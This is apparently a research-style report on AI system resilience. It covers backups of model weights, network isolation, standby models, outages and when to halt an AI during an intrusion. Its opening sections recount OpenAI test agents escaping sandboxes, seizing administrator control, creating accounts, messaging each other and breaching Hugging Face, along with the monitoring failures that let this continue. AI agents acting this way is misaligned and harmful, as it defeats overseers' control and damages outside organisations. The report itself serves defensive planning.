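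A company can also apply in advance for approved access to a commercial model. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which lets selected defenders use more of its models' abilities. Such access will not help if the intruder has cut the internet connection or the supplier is also under attack, so a local model is the better fallback for companies that can afford the hardware.

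### OpenAI's response to its own agents

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and that staff on duty advised there was no need to stop it.

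On 5 July OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. The responders took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the flaws they knew about, but they had not learned the full extent of the problem. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through a different flaw. In May an internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant this was. OpenAI could have kept the tests off while it investigated, which would have avoided both the risk of letting the agents run while watching them and the risk of restarting too soon.

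OpenAI linked its agents to the breach only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. On 19 July, agents had regained administrator control by using a signing key that earlier agents had left in storage. A new alert the same day led responders to a store of credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI then stopped the tests, blocked outbound traffic from the research environment and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

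The weights mattered because anyone who ran them could start the same kind of agent again. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all work involving that family of internal models was shut down, and it had locked away the weights. On 29 July it shut down a checkpoint it had missed. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed copies held elsewhere and began changing their encryption keys. A complete inventory would have made the missed checkpoint easier to find.

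### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as the technical report. The changes described in that report address most of the failures above, but several of those changes were unfinished.

| What went wrong | Announced change | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff let the test continue after the June alert | If teams cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity | In force as an expectation; OpenAI was still building automatic shutdown for when nobody responds |
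| Agents found indirect routes to the internet | Approved destinations only, two separate layers of network isolation, and detection of unusually large transfers | Under way |
| OpenAI missed one checkpoint in the shutdown | Tools to find and halt tests across the company by model or task | In development |
| Leaders did not grasp the early signs | Set triggers for escalation, and named authority to pause, isolate, notify and restore | In development |

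OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that claim after studying the attack. In June, an alert had reached staff without stopping the test, so the 30-minute rule may matter more than better detection.

Independent evidence about these failures is limited. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so it did not cover the decision on 27 June or the response on 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over the software store.

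On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing records of past tests, and it urged other developers to do the same. It later delayed training by six weeks and moved dozens of staff to security work, as it described in December. Those steps may reduce the chance of another intrusion, but outsiders cannot tell from them how quickly Anthropic could cut one off.

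## Keeping offline backups of models and their supporting systems

An intruder who fails to steal a model may still erase, encrypt or alter it. The developer or hospital then needs a copy that the intruder could not reach. The safest kind is an **offline backup**, which has no network connection to the systems it protects.

Official advice on backing up AI systems is thin. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), issued by seven agencies including the NSA, CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes only one recommendation on disaster recovery, which is to use backup storage that nobody can alter. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, recommends protected and regularly tested backups of validated model versions, clean training data and configuration files. Neither recommendation covers how many copies to keep, how often to make them or who should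 hold the keys, so organisations must decide these themselves.

### What to save

The weights are only one of the parts that a system needs to work again. For a hospital that runs its own model, the full list looks like this:

| Part | What happens if it is missing or the wrong version |
|---|---|
| Weights | There is no model to run |
| Tokenizer, which turns text into numbered tokens | The model receives the wrong numbers and produces nonsense |
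| Configuration, such as the model's architecture and numerical precision | The software cannot load the weights, or the answers change |
| Serving code, with the exact versions of its libraries and drivers | The model may not start on replacement machines |
| System prompt | The model answers without the hospital's standing instructions |
| Retrieval documents and their index | Answers leave out the hospital's protocols or rely on old ones |
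| Safety classifiers | Nothing screens dangerous requests and answers |
| Alert thresholds | Staff get too many alerts or too few |
| Test cases with expected outputs | Nobody can tell whether the system behaves as it did before |
| Licences, certificates and keys | Software refuses to start, or the backup stays encrypted |

A restored system can run without error messages and still behave incorrectly. Suppose a sepsis model scores each patient from 0 to 1, and the hospital found in a trial that nurses should get an alert at 0.7. After an attack, technicians restore the right weights but leave the alert threshold at the supplier's default of 0.5. The scores are the same as before, but nurses now get many more alerts and may start to ignore them.

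NIST recommends tracking versions of prompts, thresholds and guardrail rules for AI systems used in cyber defence. A clinical system needs the same records. Thiergart and colleagues recommend keeping the source code, build scripts and tests for critical components that a developer builds itself. Developers should do the same for serving code, because engineers may have to rebuild it for different machines.

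Guo and Tomlinson note that the retrieval documents usually sit on an organisation's ordinary IT systems or in the cloud, so a backup of the AI servers would leave them out. The hospital should also save the separate model that converts each document into numbers for the search index, or it will have to rebuild the index with another model.

### Making the copies

An organisation that holds its own weights can make a backup in six steps:

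1. Collect every part in the table, in versions that already work together, and run the test cases on them.
2. Compute a hash, or fingerprint, of every file. List the hashes in one document and sign it with a key that the backup machines do not hold. Without the signature, an intruder who changed a file could simply replace its hash.
3. Encrypt each copy with its own key. Hash the encrypted files as well, so that someone can check a drive without being able to read it.
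4. Write three copies on at least two kinds of storage. Keep one online for quick restores, and put one on storage that refuses all changes and deletions until a set date, even from administrators. Write the third to drives or tapes, disconnect them and lock them in another building.
5. Store the keys away from the copies. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys.
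6. Read each copy back, compare the hashes, and record the copy's location, owner and expiry date.

A backup of secret weights needs the same level of protection as the original, and belongs in the same inventory.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* also recommends irretrievably deleting models and keys once a process that exposed them has finished. This seems to conflict with keeping backups on storage that nobody can erase, but the organisation can destroy a backup's encryption key instead of erasing the backup. It should require two people to approve this, since destroying the wrong key would be as bad as losing the backup.

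### How often to copy

The interval between backups follows from the recovery point objective, or how much recent work the organisation can afford to lose:

longest interval = recovery point objective − time to finish a copy

If the hospital can lose at most 15 minutes of alerts and nurses' responses, and each copy takes 3 minutes, it has to start a new copy every 12 minutes. If an attack interrupts a copy just before it finishes, the last complete copy will have started almost 15 minutes earlier.

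Disconnecting and locking away a drive every 12 minutes is impractical, so the hospital could send the frequent copies to unalterable storage and make an offline copy each night. If an attacker destroyed everything online, the hospital would lose up to a day's records, so it should decide beforehand whether it can accept that. The weights, prompts and thresholds need a new backup only when someone changes them.

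For a developer, the cost of lost training is easier to estimate. Suppose a training run costs $1 million a day and saves a checkpoint every hour to storage connected to the cluster. A hardware failure would waste at most about $42,000 of work. If the developer copies a checkpoint to offline storage only once a week, an intruder who wipes the connected storage could destroy up to $7 million of work. Daily offline copies would reduce that to $1 million, but staff would have to move and guard seven times as many drives.

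### Weighing loss against theft

Suppose each copy of a developer's model has a 5 per cent chance of loss and a 1 per cent chance of theft over some period, all independent. (These figures are invented.) With three copies, the chance of losing all of them is

0.05³ = 0.000125, or 0.0125 per cent,

and the chance that a thief takes at least one is

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03, or 3 per cent.

The developer has made total loss 400 times less likely and theft three times more likely. That trade-off would be good for most files, but perhaps not for the weights of a dangerous model.

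Encryption makes extra copies less risky, because a thief needs both a copy and the key. But the developer also needs the key to restore the model. If one master key unlocks all three copies, and the developer keeps it in one place with the same 5 per cent chance of loss, the chance of losing the model returns to about 5 per cent, however many more copies the developer makes.

The developer can avoid this with secret sharing, a mathematical method of splitting a key. It might create five shares such that any three rebuild the key and any two reveal nothing about it. If each share has the same chances of loss and theft as a copy, the developer loses the key only if at least three shares disappear:

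10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 per cent.

A thief would have to steal three shares as well as a copy. The results for several arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the model | Chance that a thief can read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, unencrypted | 5% | 1% |
| Three copies, unencrypted | 0.0125% | 3% |
| Three encrypted copies, key in one place | 5% | 0.03% |
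| Three encrypted copies, key in two parts, both needed | 9.8% | 0.0003% |
| Three encrypted copies, five key shares, any three enough | 0.13% | 0.00003% |
| Three encrypted copies, five key shares, any two enough | 0.016% | 0.003% |

Splitting a backup's encryption key between two people protects well against theft, but the developer loses access to the backup if either part is lost. Adding spare shares lets the developer recover the key after losing one. Requiring any three of five shares to rebuild the key suits a model whose theft would be catastrophic, while requiring two of five may suit a hospital that worries more about losing its system. Even with three of five, the developer is about nine times as likely to lose the key as to lose all three copies of the backup.

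A hospital that runs an unmodified open-weight model can ignore the theft column and keep as many copies as it likes.

In practice, the chances of losing each copy are rarely independent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that an intruder takes over an administrator account that can erase all three copies, the chance of losing them all rises from 0.0125 per cent to about 1 per cent. Adding a fourth copy under the same account would hardly help, so it is better to keep one copy where that account cannot erase it. Key shares also lose much of their value if all five holders work in one office or use the same model of storage device.

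Holders also leave, die or forget where they put their shares, so somebody should check at least once a year that every share still exists and works. When a holder leaves, the developer should issue a new set of shares and destroy the old ones, because otherwise three former holders could still rebuild the key. The developer should also make sure the encrypted backup does not contain the only copy of its own key, which can easily happen if the backup includes the key server.

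### What the SL5 draft leaves out

Thiergart and colleagues name availability as one of three objectives of their SL5 draft, alongside confidentiality and integrity. The draft adapts NIST's catalogue of controls and includes controls from ten of the catalogue's families, but none from the contingency planning family, which covers backups, alternative storage sites and recovery.

The first revision covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves the rest to the existing US government baselines it will build on (IL6, FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253). Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 needs most of the controls in high-security baselines, and they plan to map those controls in later revisions. A developer working from the draft alone would therefore have no backup requirements to follow, although the omission does not mean that they have rejected backups. Some backup preparations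 also take years, especially building a second secure site, so there is a good case for including them in the first revision.

The draft's other rules make that second site more important, because each weight enclave has to sit in one building. A fire, a flood or a saboteur could destroy all its machines and any backup stored beside them. A copy for another site would normally have to travel on encrypted drives. The drives would need a room built to the draft's standard for protected information, which probably rules out a bank vault or commercial archive. Such a room needs an intrusion alarm, with a response within 15 minutes if everything is in approved locked containers and within 5 minutes if it is not.

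A room of backup drives cannot run the model, so to restore service after losing a building, the developer also needs a second enclave with its own accelerators and staff. The draft requires two authorised people to be present in these rooms at all times. If every custodian lives near the first building, a regional disaster could leave the developer with an intact copy but nobody who can approve loading it.

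Two sites can also fail together if they share a power supply. The draft does not specify how isolated a site's power, cooling and fire suppression should be from those of other sites.

The accelerators in an enclave hold encryption keys and may erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. This is useful if someone is attacking the chip, but a fire or false alarm could also destroy the keys. The developer should therefore keep shares of the backup keys outside the enclave.

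### Backups that fail when needed

Ransomware gangs often target backups, because a victim that can restore its systems has less reason to pay. They succeed easily if the backup server accepts the same administrator passwords as the victim's other systems. Mirroring, which immediately copies every change to a second machine, does not help because it copies deletions too. An organisation can check its exposure by asking whether any single account could erase every copy.

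Much of the engineering that keeps AI data centres running deals with hardware failures. Guo and Tomlinson recommend spare hardware, checkpoints, and software that recomputes only the part of a training step that a fault destroyed. These measures save a lot of computing time, but they do not protect the checkpoints from an intruder with permission to delete them.

A backup may also contain the attacker's changes. Suppose an intruder alters a hospital's dosing documents on 1 March, and the hospital notices on 20 March. If it keeps daily copies for 14 days, every copy contains the false doses. It could instead keep daily copies for two months and monthly ones for two years, which costs little for documents. For large weight files, keeping the signed copy of each release is more practical.

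A valid signature proves only that a file has not changed since someone signed it. If an intruder altered the file before then, the signature will still be valid. Faulty chips can cause the same problem. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a chip gets a calculation wrong. If such an error damages a checkpoint before the developer computes its hash, the hash will match the damaged file. Running the test cases before signing catches some of these problems. NIST warns that even a clean older version may have the same weakness as the current one, so it may not be safe to use.

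Many organisations find out whether a backup works only when they need it. If each of the ten parts in the table independently has a 95 per cent chance of restoring correctly, all ten will work only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). To test the backup, the organisation has to restore the whole system on clean machines, using only the backup and the stored keys. Comparing hashes will not reveal that a licence has expired or that the old driver doesn't support the new chips.

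### Models that the user cannot copy

The official guidance is little help to a hospital that uses a model over the internet and so has no weights to back up. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024), one of the seven agencies behind it, says the guidance does not apply to organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others.

The hospital can still save its prompts, documents, thresholds, test cases and records, along with the exact name of the model version it uses. The test cases are especially valuable because the hospital can run them on a different model and compare the answers. Prompts written for one model may work badly with another.

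The hospital should ask the supplier how it backs up the model, how quickly it could restore it, and how much notice it gives before withdrawing a version. It could also ask the supplier to deposit the weights with a third party, which would release them if the supplier failed. A frontier developer will probably refuse, since the deposit would be one more copy to steal. In practice, the hospital can protect itself against losing the model by having another one ready, either a second supplier's model or an open-weight model that it can copy and store itself.

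## Separating networks and providing standby systems for deployed AI

A standby model is useful only if the rest of the system can still reach it. A contract with a second supplier will not help a hospital that has lost its login service or internet connection. Before paying for a standby, the hospital needs to know what its AI tool depends on and how an intruder could get to the tool.

### Mapping what the tool depends on

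A hospital might use an AI tool to check head CT scans. The tool sends each scan to a model in the cloud, which returns a score for how likely the patient is to have bleeding in the brain. A score above 0.7 moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's reading list. The radiologist still reads every scan, so the tool changes only the order, but waiting two hours instead of five minutes may badly harm a patient with a bleed.

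The simplest way to map the dependencies is to follow one scan from the scanner to the radiologist's screen and write down every system it passes through. The hospital then lists what each system needs to work. This usually turns up dependencies people forget, such as a licence server or a security certificate that will expire.

| Dependency | What it does | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
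| Identity service | Logs in the staff and the tool | Radiologists cannot open the list, or the tool cannot connect |
| Network and internet link | Carry scans out and scores back | Scans queue inside the hospital |
| Data feeds from the scanner, image archive and patient records | Supply the scan and say whose it is | The tool gets no scans, or a score goes to the wrong patient |
| Model provider | Runs the model | No scores arrive |
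| Cloud region, a group of data centres in one area | Houses the machines the provider uses | No scores arrive, even if other regions are working |
| Display | Shows the reordered list | Scores arrive but nobody sees them |

Some of these failures are easy to miss. If scores stop arriving, the list stays in order of arrival, as it does on a day with no suspected bleeds. The display should therefore show when the tool last scored a scan and label any unscored scan "not checked".

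The provider also has dependencies, which the hospital usually cannot see. More than two and a half hours into an OpenAI outage on 23 July 2026, BTW Media reported that OpenAI was working with a "downstream infrastructure provider" but had not named it or disclosed the cause or location. A hospital with a standby at another AI company could not have told whether the same fault would affect its standby. Before signing, the hospital should ask both suppliers which cloud company, region, login service and traffic-filtering company they rely on.

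### Where to divide the network

With the map, the hospital can decide where to put barriers. An intruder who gets into the office network through a fraudulent email should not be able to reach the imaging tool, and an intruder who controls the AI should not be able to reach the scanners. The hospital can achieve much of this by blocking all traffic around the tool except four connections:

1. Scanners send images to the archive. They accept no connections from the office network or the AI tool.
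2. The archive sends copies of head scans to a gateway, a server that does nothing except pass data between the hospital and the model.
3. The gateway removes patients' names and sends the scans to the provider's address, and to no other.
4. The gateway accepts only a scan number and a score in return, and passes them to the reading list.

These barriers achieve little if one administrator's password works on both sides. The people who manage the imaging systems need separate administrative accounts, and preferably separate computers. The identity service is harder to divide, because many hospitals use a single one for everybody. If an intruder takes it over and the hospital has to shut it down, radiologists lose access to their reading list even if the list itself wasn't attacked. A few emergency accounts stored on the imaging workstations would let them log in.

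When designing the barrier between the AI and the equipment, the hospital should assume that an attacker can make the model return anything, either by breaking into the provider or by hiding instructions in text attached to a scan. The gateway accepts only a number, so a compromised model cannot delete images or change a scanner's radiation dose, but it can still give wrong scores. The hospital can limit the damage by letting the tool move scans up the list but never down. An attacker could then hide real bleeds among false alarms by flagging everything, so the gateway should also track the proportion of flagged scans. If the tool normally flags about 12 scans in 100 and suddenly flags 40, the gateway can return the list to order of arrival and alert someone.

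OpenAI's experience in autumn 2026 is a reason to test barriers like these. The company set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's findings that software flaws and misconfigured services let agents "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". A hospital that gives an AI agent logins and software tools is much closer to OpenAI's position than one using a scan-reading model that can only return a number, since that model has far fewer ways to break out than OpenAI's agents had.

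The gateway can also be the weak point. One flaw OpenAI found was in Brotli, a data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), an attacker could send malicious data and run their own code on affected systems, including ones that use Envoy, a program that often serves as a gateway. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version at the time, so a hospital that installed every update promptly would still have been exposed for months.

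### How much a second service helps

A service that works 99.5 per cent of the time is down for

0.005 × 8,760 hours ≈ 44 hours a year.

If the hospital has two such services and their failures are independent, both are down together for

0.005² × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.22 hours, or 13 minutes a year.

This calculation, which suppliers of standby systems like, depends heavily on the two services failing independently. If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from causes that hit both at once, the shared part alone is 4.4 hours. The other nine-tenths overlap by chance for about 11 minutes, which brings the total to about 4.6 hours, or about 20 times what the simple calculation suggests. Finding and removing a shared dependency will usually reduce downtime more than adding a third service.

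Failures elsewhere in the chain can still take the tool down even if the model provider has a standby. Suppose that each of the six dependencies in the table works 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All six work at the same time 0.999⁶ of the time, or 99.4 per cent, so the tool is down for about 52 hours a year. A perfect standby for the model provider would reduce that to about 44 hours, all caused by the other five dependencies.

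### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Faults caused the largest recent outages. The table lists two at cloud companies in 2025, as the companies explained them, and three from 2026 reported on OpenAI's status page.

| Date | Service | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–20 October 2025 | Amazon Web Services, northern Virginia region | About 15 hours | A fault in the software that manages internet addresses for a database service |
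| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare, which filters and carries traffic for many websites | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in all | A configuration file grew too large for the software that reads it |
| 23 February 2026 | ChatGPT for business customers | 36 minutes from first notice to recovery | Not stated |
| 23 July 2026 | ChatGPT, OpenAI's API (the connection that customers' software uses) and Codex, its coding tool | 6 hours 42 minutes | Faulty network maintenance at a supplier, then the supplier's own protection against attacks |
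| 25 July 2026 | The same three | 51 minutes, then 34 minutes | An incompatible configuration update that broke logins |

ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both depended on Cloudflare and had trouble during its outage, so a hospital with one as its main service and the other as standby could have lost both. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected a large attack, which shows how hard it can be to tell an attack from a fault during an outage.

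In its report on 23 July, OpenAI (2026) explains that the supplier's maintenance system extended a routine job to extra network devices and removed the routes that carried traffic in and out of a region. The errors began at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time. According to BTW Media, OpenAI opened an incident on its status page 52 minutes later, and engineers began moving traffic to other regions 13 minutes after that. A hospital that waited for the status page would have gone nearly an hour without scores. A hospital can notice an outage much sooner by sending the model a test scan every minute and checking the answer.

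Both July outages also returned after an apparent recovery. On 23 July, service had begun to recover by 11:16, but the supplier's automatic defences then started dropping traffic in more regions, and full recovery took until 14:26. On 25 July, according to OpenAI (2026), engineers undid the bad update, but a bug in the system meant to block it let an automatic process reinstall it about an hour and a half later. A hospital that switched back as soon as the main service recovered would have lost its scores twice. If the standby is working well, it makes sense to stay on it for several hours.

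A provider's reliability is hard to determine. Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026), from an independent monitoring site, counts 90 outages between 27 January and 7 October 2026, totalling 39 hours 21 minutes, which implies about 99.4 per cent availability. But the list includes minor problems, such as a fault in starting new threads in a desktop app. Pingoru also publishes the number of hours in which any incident was open, however small. In June alone there were 392 such hours, more than half the month.

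Neither figure measures the share of a particular hospital's requests that failed. OpenAI's *Elevated Error Rate for ChatGPT Conversations for Business and Enterprise Customers* (2026) warns that availability varies with the customer's subscription, model and features. The hospital should log its own failed requests and use those in the calculation.

### Denial of service

Attackers can also cause outages. In a denial-of-service attack, they send so much traffic or so many requests that real users cannot get through. The attack is called distributed, or DDoS, if the traffic comes from many machines at once. In January 2025 DeepSeek restricted new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks, though it published little that outsiders could use to check this claim.

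Attackers can overload a language model with few requests because some requests take far more work than others. For example, a service that can produce 100,000 tokens a second could handle about 333 ordinary requests a second at 300 tokens each. An attacker who asks for answers of 30,000 tokens could use up all of that capacity with fewer than four requests a second, which a filter that counts requests would not detect. The provider should therefore limit the number of tokens each customer can use, cap the length of answers, and reserve some capacity for safety-critical customers.

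Someone can cut a hospital off from its AI provider without attacking the provider, by stealing the hospital's access key and using up its allowance. The provider will then refuse the hospital's own requests. The provider can prevent this by accepting the key only from the hospital's gateway. The hospital should also have a separate key and allowance for its imaging tool, so that an office chatbot cannot use up the tool's allowance. If that key has a spending limit, reaching it should trigger a phone call rather than a cut-off.

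An attacker can also flood the hospital's internet link with traffic. Neither the AI provider nor a second provider can help, because the scans cannot reach either one. The hospital needs upstream filtering by its internet company, a second link that takes a different route, or a standby system that runs on site.

Defences against traffic floods can also block real users, as happened in the second half of the 23 July outage. OpenAI had to ask its supplier to lift protections on critical systems and raise network limits, and it now wants the supplier's defences to be more selective. A hospital should tell its provider which addresses its scans come from and how many scans to expect after a major accident, when a sudden rise in traffic could look like an attack.

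### When the provider withdraws the model

A provider can also withdraw a model deliberately. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it for all users on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government had applied export controls to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

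Customers therefore lost the model for about 19 days, or 456 hours, which is more downtime than 99.5 per cent availability allows in ten years. Few hospitals would have depended on a model that was three days old, so the suspension probably did little harm to patients, but the same order a year after release could have done a great deal of harm.

Neither a second region nor a different cloud company would have helped, because Anthropic had withdrawn the model everywhere. On 30 June, Anthropic said its own services would have Fable 5 back the next day, while customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would get it "as quickly as possible". The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so a hospital with prompts and thresholds ready for one of those could have kept working. Hospitals outside the United States face a greater risk, because a provider that learns to check nationality could obey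 the next such order by cutting off only them. They therefore have a stronger reason to keep a model on their own machines.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 sounds similar but does not seem to have affected customers. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company had stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. A hospital whose AI agent uses tools might reasonably have feared losing it. But The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training and "internal inference", meaning the company's own use of the models, on 1 October, after 11 days. None of the reports mentions a customer losing service. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued during an earlier pause in the summer.

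News reports gave different reasons for the September pause. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. The Tribune and The Straits Times attributed it to a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. The second explanation is more likely because it comes from OpenAI's later account and fits the dates. In both accounts, OpenAI paused because of its own models' behaviour, not an outside attack. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, and customers have no guarantee that the next pause will leave their service running. A hospital should ask for a contract that sets a notice period for planned withdrawals and says which model it will get in an emergency.

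### Choosing a standby

The hospital has five main choices if the imaging tool's model becomes unavailable.

| Standby | Cost | Time to switch | Quality | What it does not protect against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model in a second region | Low, unless the hospital reserves capacity | Seconds to minutes, if automatic | The same | Bad updates, login failures, withdrawal of the model |
| Second provider | A second contract, connection and validation | Minutes | Can be similar, after adjustment | Loss of the internet link; anything the two providers share |
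| Smaller model on site | Hardware, and staff to maintain it | Seconds if already loaded, longer if not | Usually lower | Loss of the hospital's own power, network or logins |
| Fixed rules | Very low | Seconds | Lower, because rules ignore the image | Loss of the data feeds or display |
| No AI | No equipment, but more work for staff | Immediate, if staff have practised | Depends on staffing | A lack of trained staff |

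For this tool, a fixed rule could put emergency patients with head injuries first, starting with those on blood-thinning drugs. The rule would miss some bleeds that the model would catch, but it can take over almost at once. Speed matters because most outages are short. Pingoru's 90 outages lasted an average of 26 minutes, so staff who need 20 minutes to move to a second provider gain only 6 minutes in an average outage.

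A sensible arrangement is for the rule to take over automatically after two or three failed test scans, and for the hospital to switch to a second provider if the outage lasts more than about 15 minutes. The hospital should reserve capacity with that provider, because many other customers will also switch to it during a large outage. A local model is harder to justify for a small hospital, which would have to secure and update a machine it rarely used. It is worthwhile if the internet link often fails or the hospital already has suitable hardware. With a local model, there is also no outside provider to refuse requests, which is why Hugging Face used one during its own investigation. If none of these options works, staff order the list by hand.

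### Checking the substitute before it is needed

A standby model needs its own threshold, because a score of 0.7 from one model does not mean the same as 0.7 from another. The hospital can find the right threshold by running both models on past scans whose results it already knows. The figures here are invented, for 1,000 scans of which 50 show a bleed:

| Model and threshold | Bleeds flagged, out of 50 | Other scans flagged, out of 950 |
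|---|---|---|
| Main model at 0.7 | 47 | 76 |
| Standby at 0.7 | 33 | 20 |
| Standby at 0.45 | 47 | 190 |

If the hospital switched to the standby model and kept the old threshold, the tool would miss 17 bleeds instead of 3. Nothing on the screen would look wrong, and there would be fewer false alarms. At a threshold of 0.45, the standby finds as many bleeds as the main model, but radiologists have 237 flagged scans to read first instead of 123. The hospital has to decide in advance whether radiologists could cope with the extra scans. If not, it could choose a threshold between the old one and 0.45, or use the standby only at night, when there are fewer scans.

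Fifty bleeds are too few to estimate a model's success rate with much confidence. A model that flags 47 of 50 has a measured rate of 94 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84 to 98 per cent. With 188 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 90 to 97 per cent. The past scans should also come from all the hospital's scanners and include the kinds of patient it treats, since a model can do well on average but badly on children.

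The results no longer hold once a provider changes its model or the safeguards around it. Fable 5 returned under the same name with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's account, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and users get a notice. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that the model's debugging score in tests by a group called BridgeMind fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after its return. Nobody has independently verified that result, and coding tests are poor evidence about medical images. But a hospital's software could easily ignore a notice meant for a person and apply one model's threshold to another model's scores. The gateway should check which model produced each answer and withhold scores from any model the hospital has not tested.

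The hospital can catch later changes by sending one scan in 20 to the standby year-round and comparing its scores with the main model's. The hospital then pays for about 5 per cent more scans to be scored, but the routine also reveals an expired key or a broken connection before the standby is needed.

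## Deciding whether to continue, reduce or halt an AI system during an intrusion

A standby takes over when the main system stops working, but during an intrusion the main system may still be giving answers, and the organisation has to decide whether staff should keep using them. Stopping a sound system takes away help that staff rely on, while keeping a tampered one running means they may act on an attacker's answers.

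The closest official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency CISA wrote with the NSA, Australia's cyber agency and six other bodies. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the pumps in a waterworks. The agencies tell operators to set thresholds in advance for reverting to non-AI systems, keep the ability to return to ordinary automation or manual control, and update their emergency plans with steps for bypassing or replacing the AI. They leave each operator to choose the thresholds and decide who may order a halt.

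Nothing seems to have replaced this guidance in 2026. *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, an October ExecutiveGov report on newer NSA advice, still cites it. In April, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a related document that NIST is working on.

### Which systems are safe to switch off

A water company might use AI to adjust pump speeds and save electricity. If the company switches the AI off, its ordinary controllers keep the water flowing, but its electricity bill rises. An intruder who controlled the AI might burst a main. The company should therefore switch the AI off at the first serious suspicion of an intrusion.

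Patients with sepsis keep getting worse whether or not a hospital's sepsis warning system is running, so switching it off does not make them safe. The hospital can halt the system safely only if nurses start scoring patients for sepsis risk by hand at the same time.

One product can combine both kinds of function. If the sepsis system also orders blood tests by itself, the hospital could switch off the ordering and keep the warnings. The harm from a halt also depends on how long it lasts. A tool that reorders drugs can stay off for a day without harm, but after two weeks the pharmacy may run short. For each function, the hospital should write down what would happen in the first hour, day and week without it.

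CISA and its partners say large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology. A company that follows this advice will be able to switch off most of its AI functions safely. The agencies also tell buyers to make sure they, not the supplier, control when AI features are disabled. Without a contract term giving it that control, a water company might be able to turn off the AI only by turning off the pump controller too.

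### Wrong answers that look normal

Nurses know to check patients themselves when a screen goes blank, but if a tampered system gives a sick patient a low risk score, they may pay that patient less attention than they would have without any system. CISA and its partners describe the same problem in industry, where operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety information because the AI missed it.

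Counting the warnings may take days to reveal the tampering. Suppose the sepsis system scores 200 patients a day and normally issues 24 warnings, and an intruder makes it drop a quarter of them, leaving 18. The daily count has a standard deviation of about 5, so 18 warnings in a day looks ordinary. The total shortfall would take about five days to reach three standard deviations of the total count, a common alarm threshold. By then the system would have dropped about 30 warnings.

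Running test patients with known answers through the system can expose crude tampering within minutes, but a careful intruder could leave those answers correct. An independent check is harder to evade. The agencies suggest training industrial staff to compare the AI's output with other evidence, such as temperature, vibration or what they see and hear. In the hospital, nurses could score 20 randomly chosen unflagged patients by hand each day, which would give them about a 50% chance of finding a dropped warning on the first day.

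### The decision rule

The hospital can compare its options by the number of serious cases that each would miss. These figures are invented, for every 1,000 patients:

- With a sound system, nurses miss 20 serious cases.
- Working alone, they miss 30.
- With a tampered system, they miss 80.

If *p* is the chance that an intruder has tampered with the system, continuing to use it will on average miss

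20 × (1 − *p*) + 80 × *p* = 20 + 60*p* cases.

Continuing is better than halting only while 20 + 60*p* is less than 30, which means while *p* is below one in six. In general, the hospital should continue only while

*p* < (missed by staff alone − missed with a sound system) ÷ (missed with a tampered system − missed with a sound system).

If unaided nurses would miss 50 cases instead of 30, the limit rises to 30 ÷ 60, or one in two.

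| Chance of tampering | Missed if the hospital continues | Better choice if nurses alone miss 30 | Better choice if nurses alone miss 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
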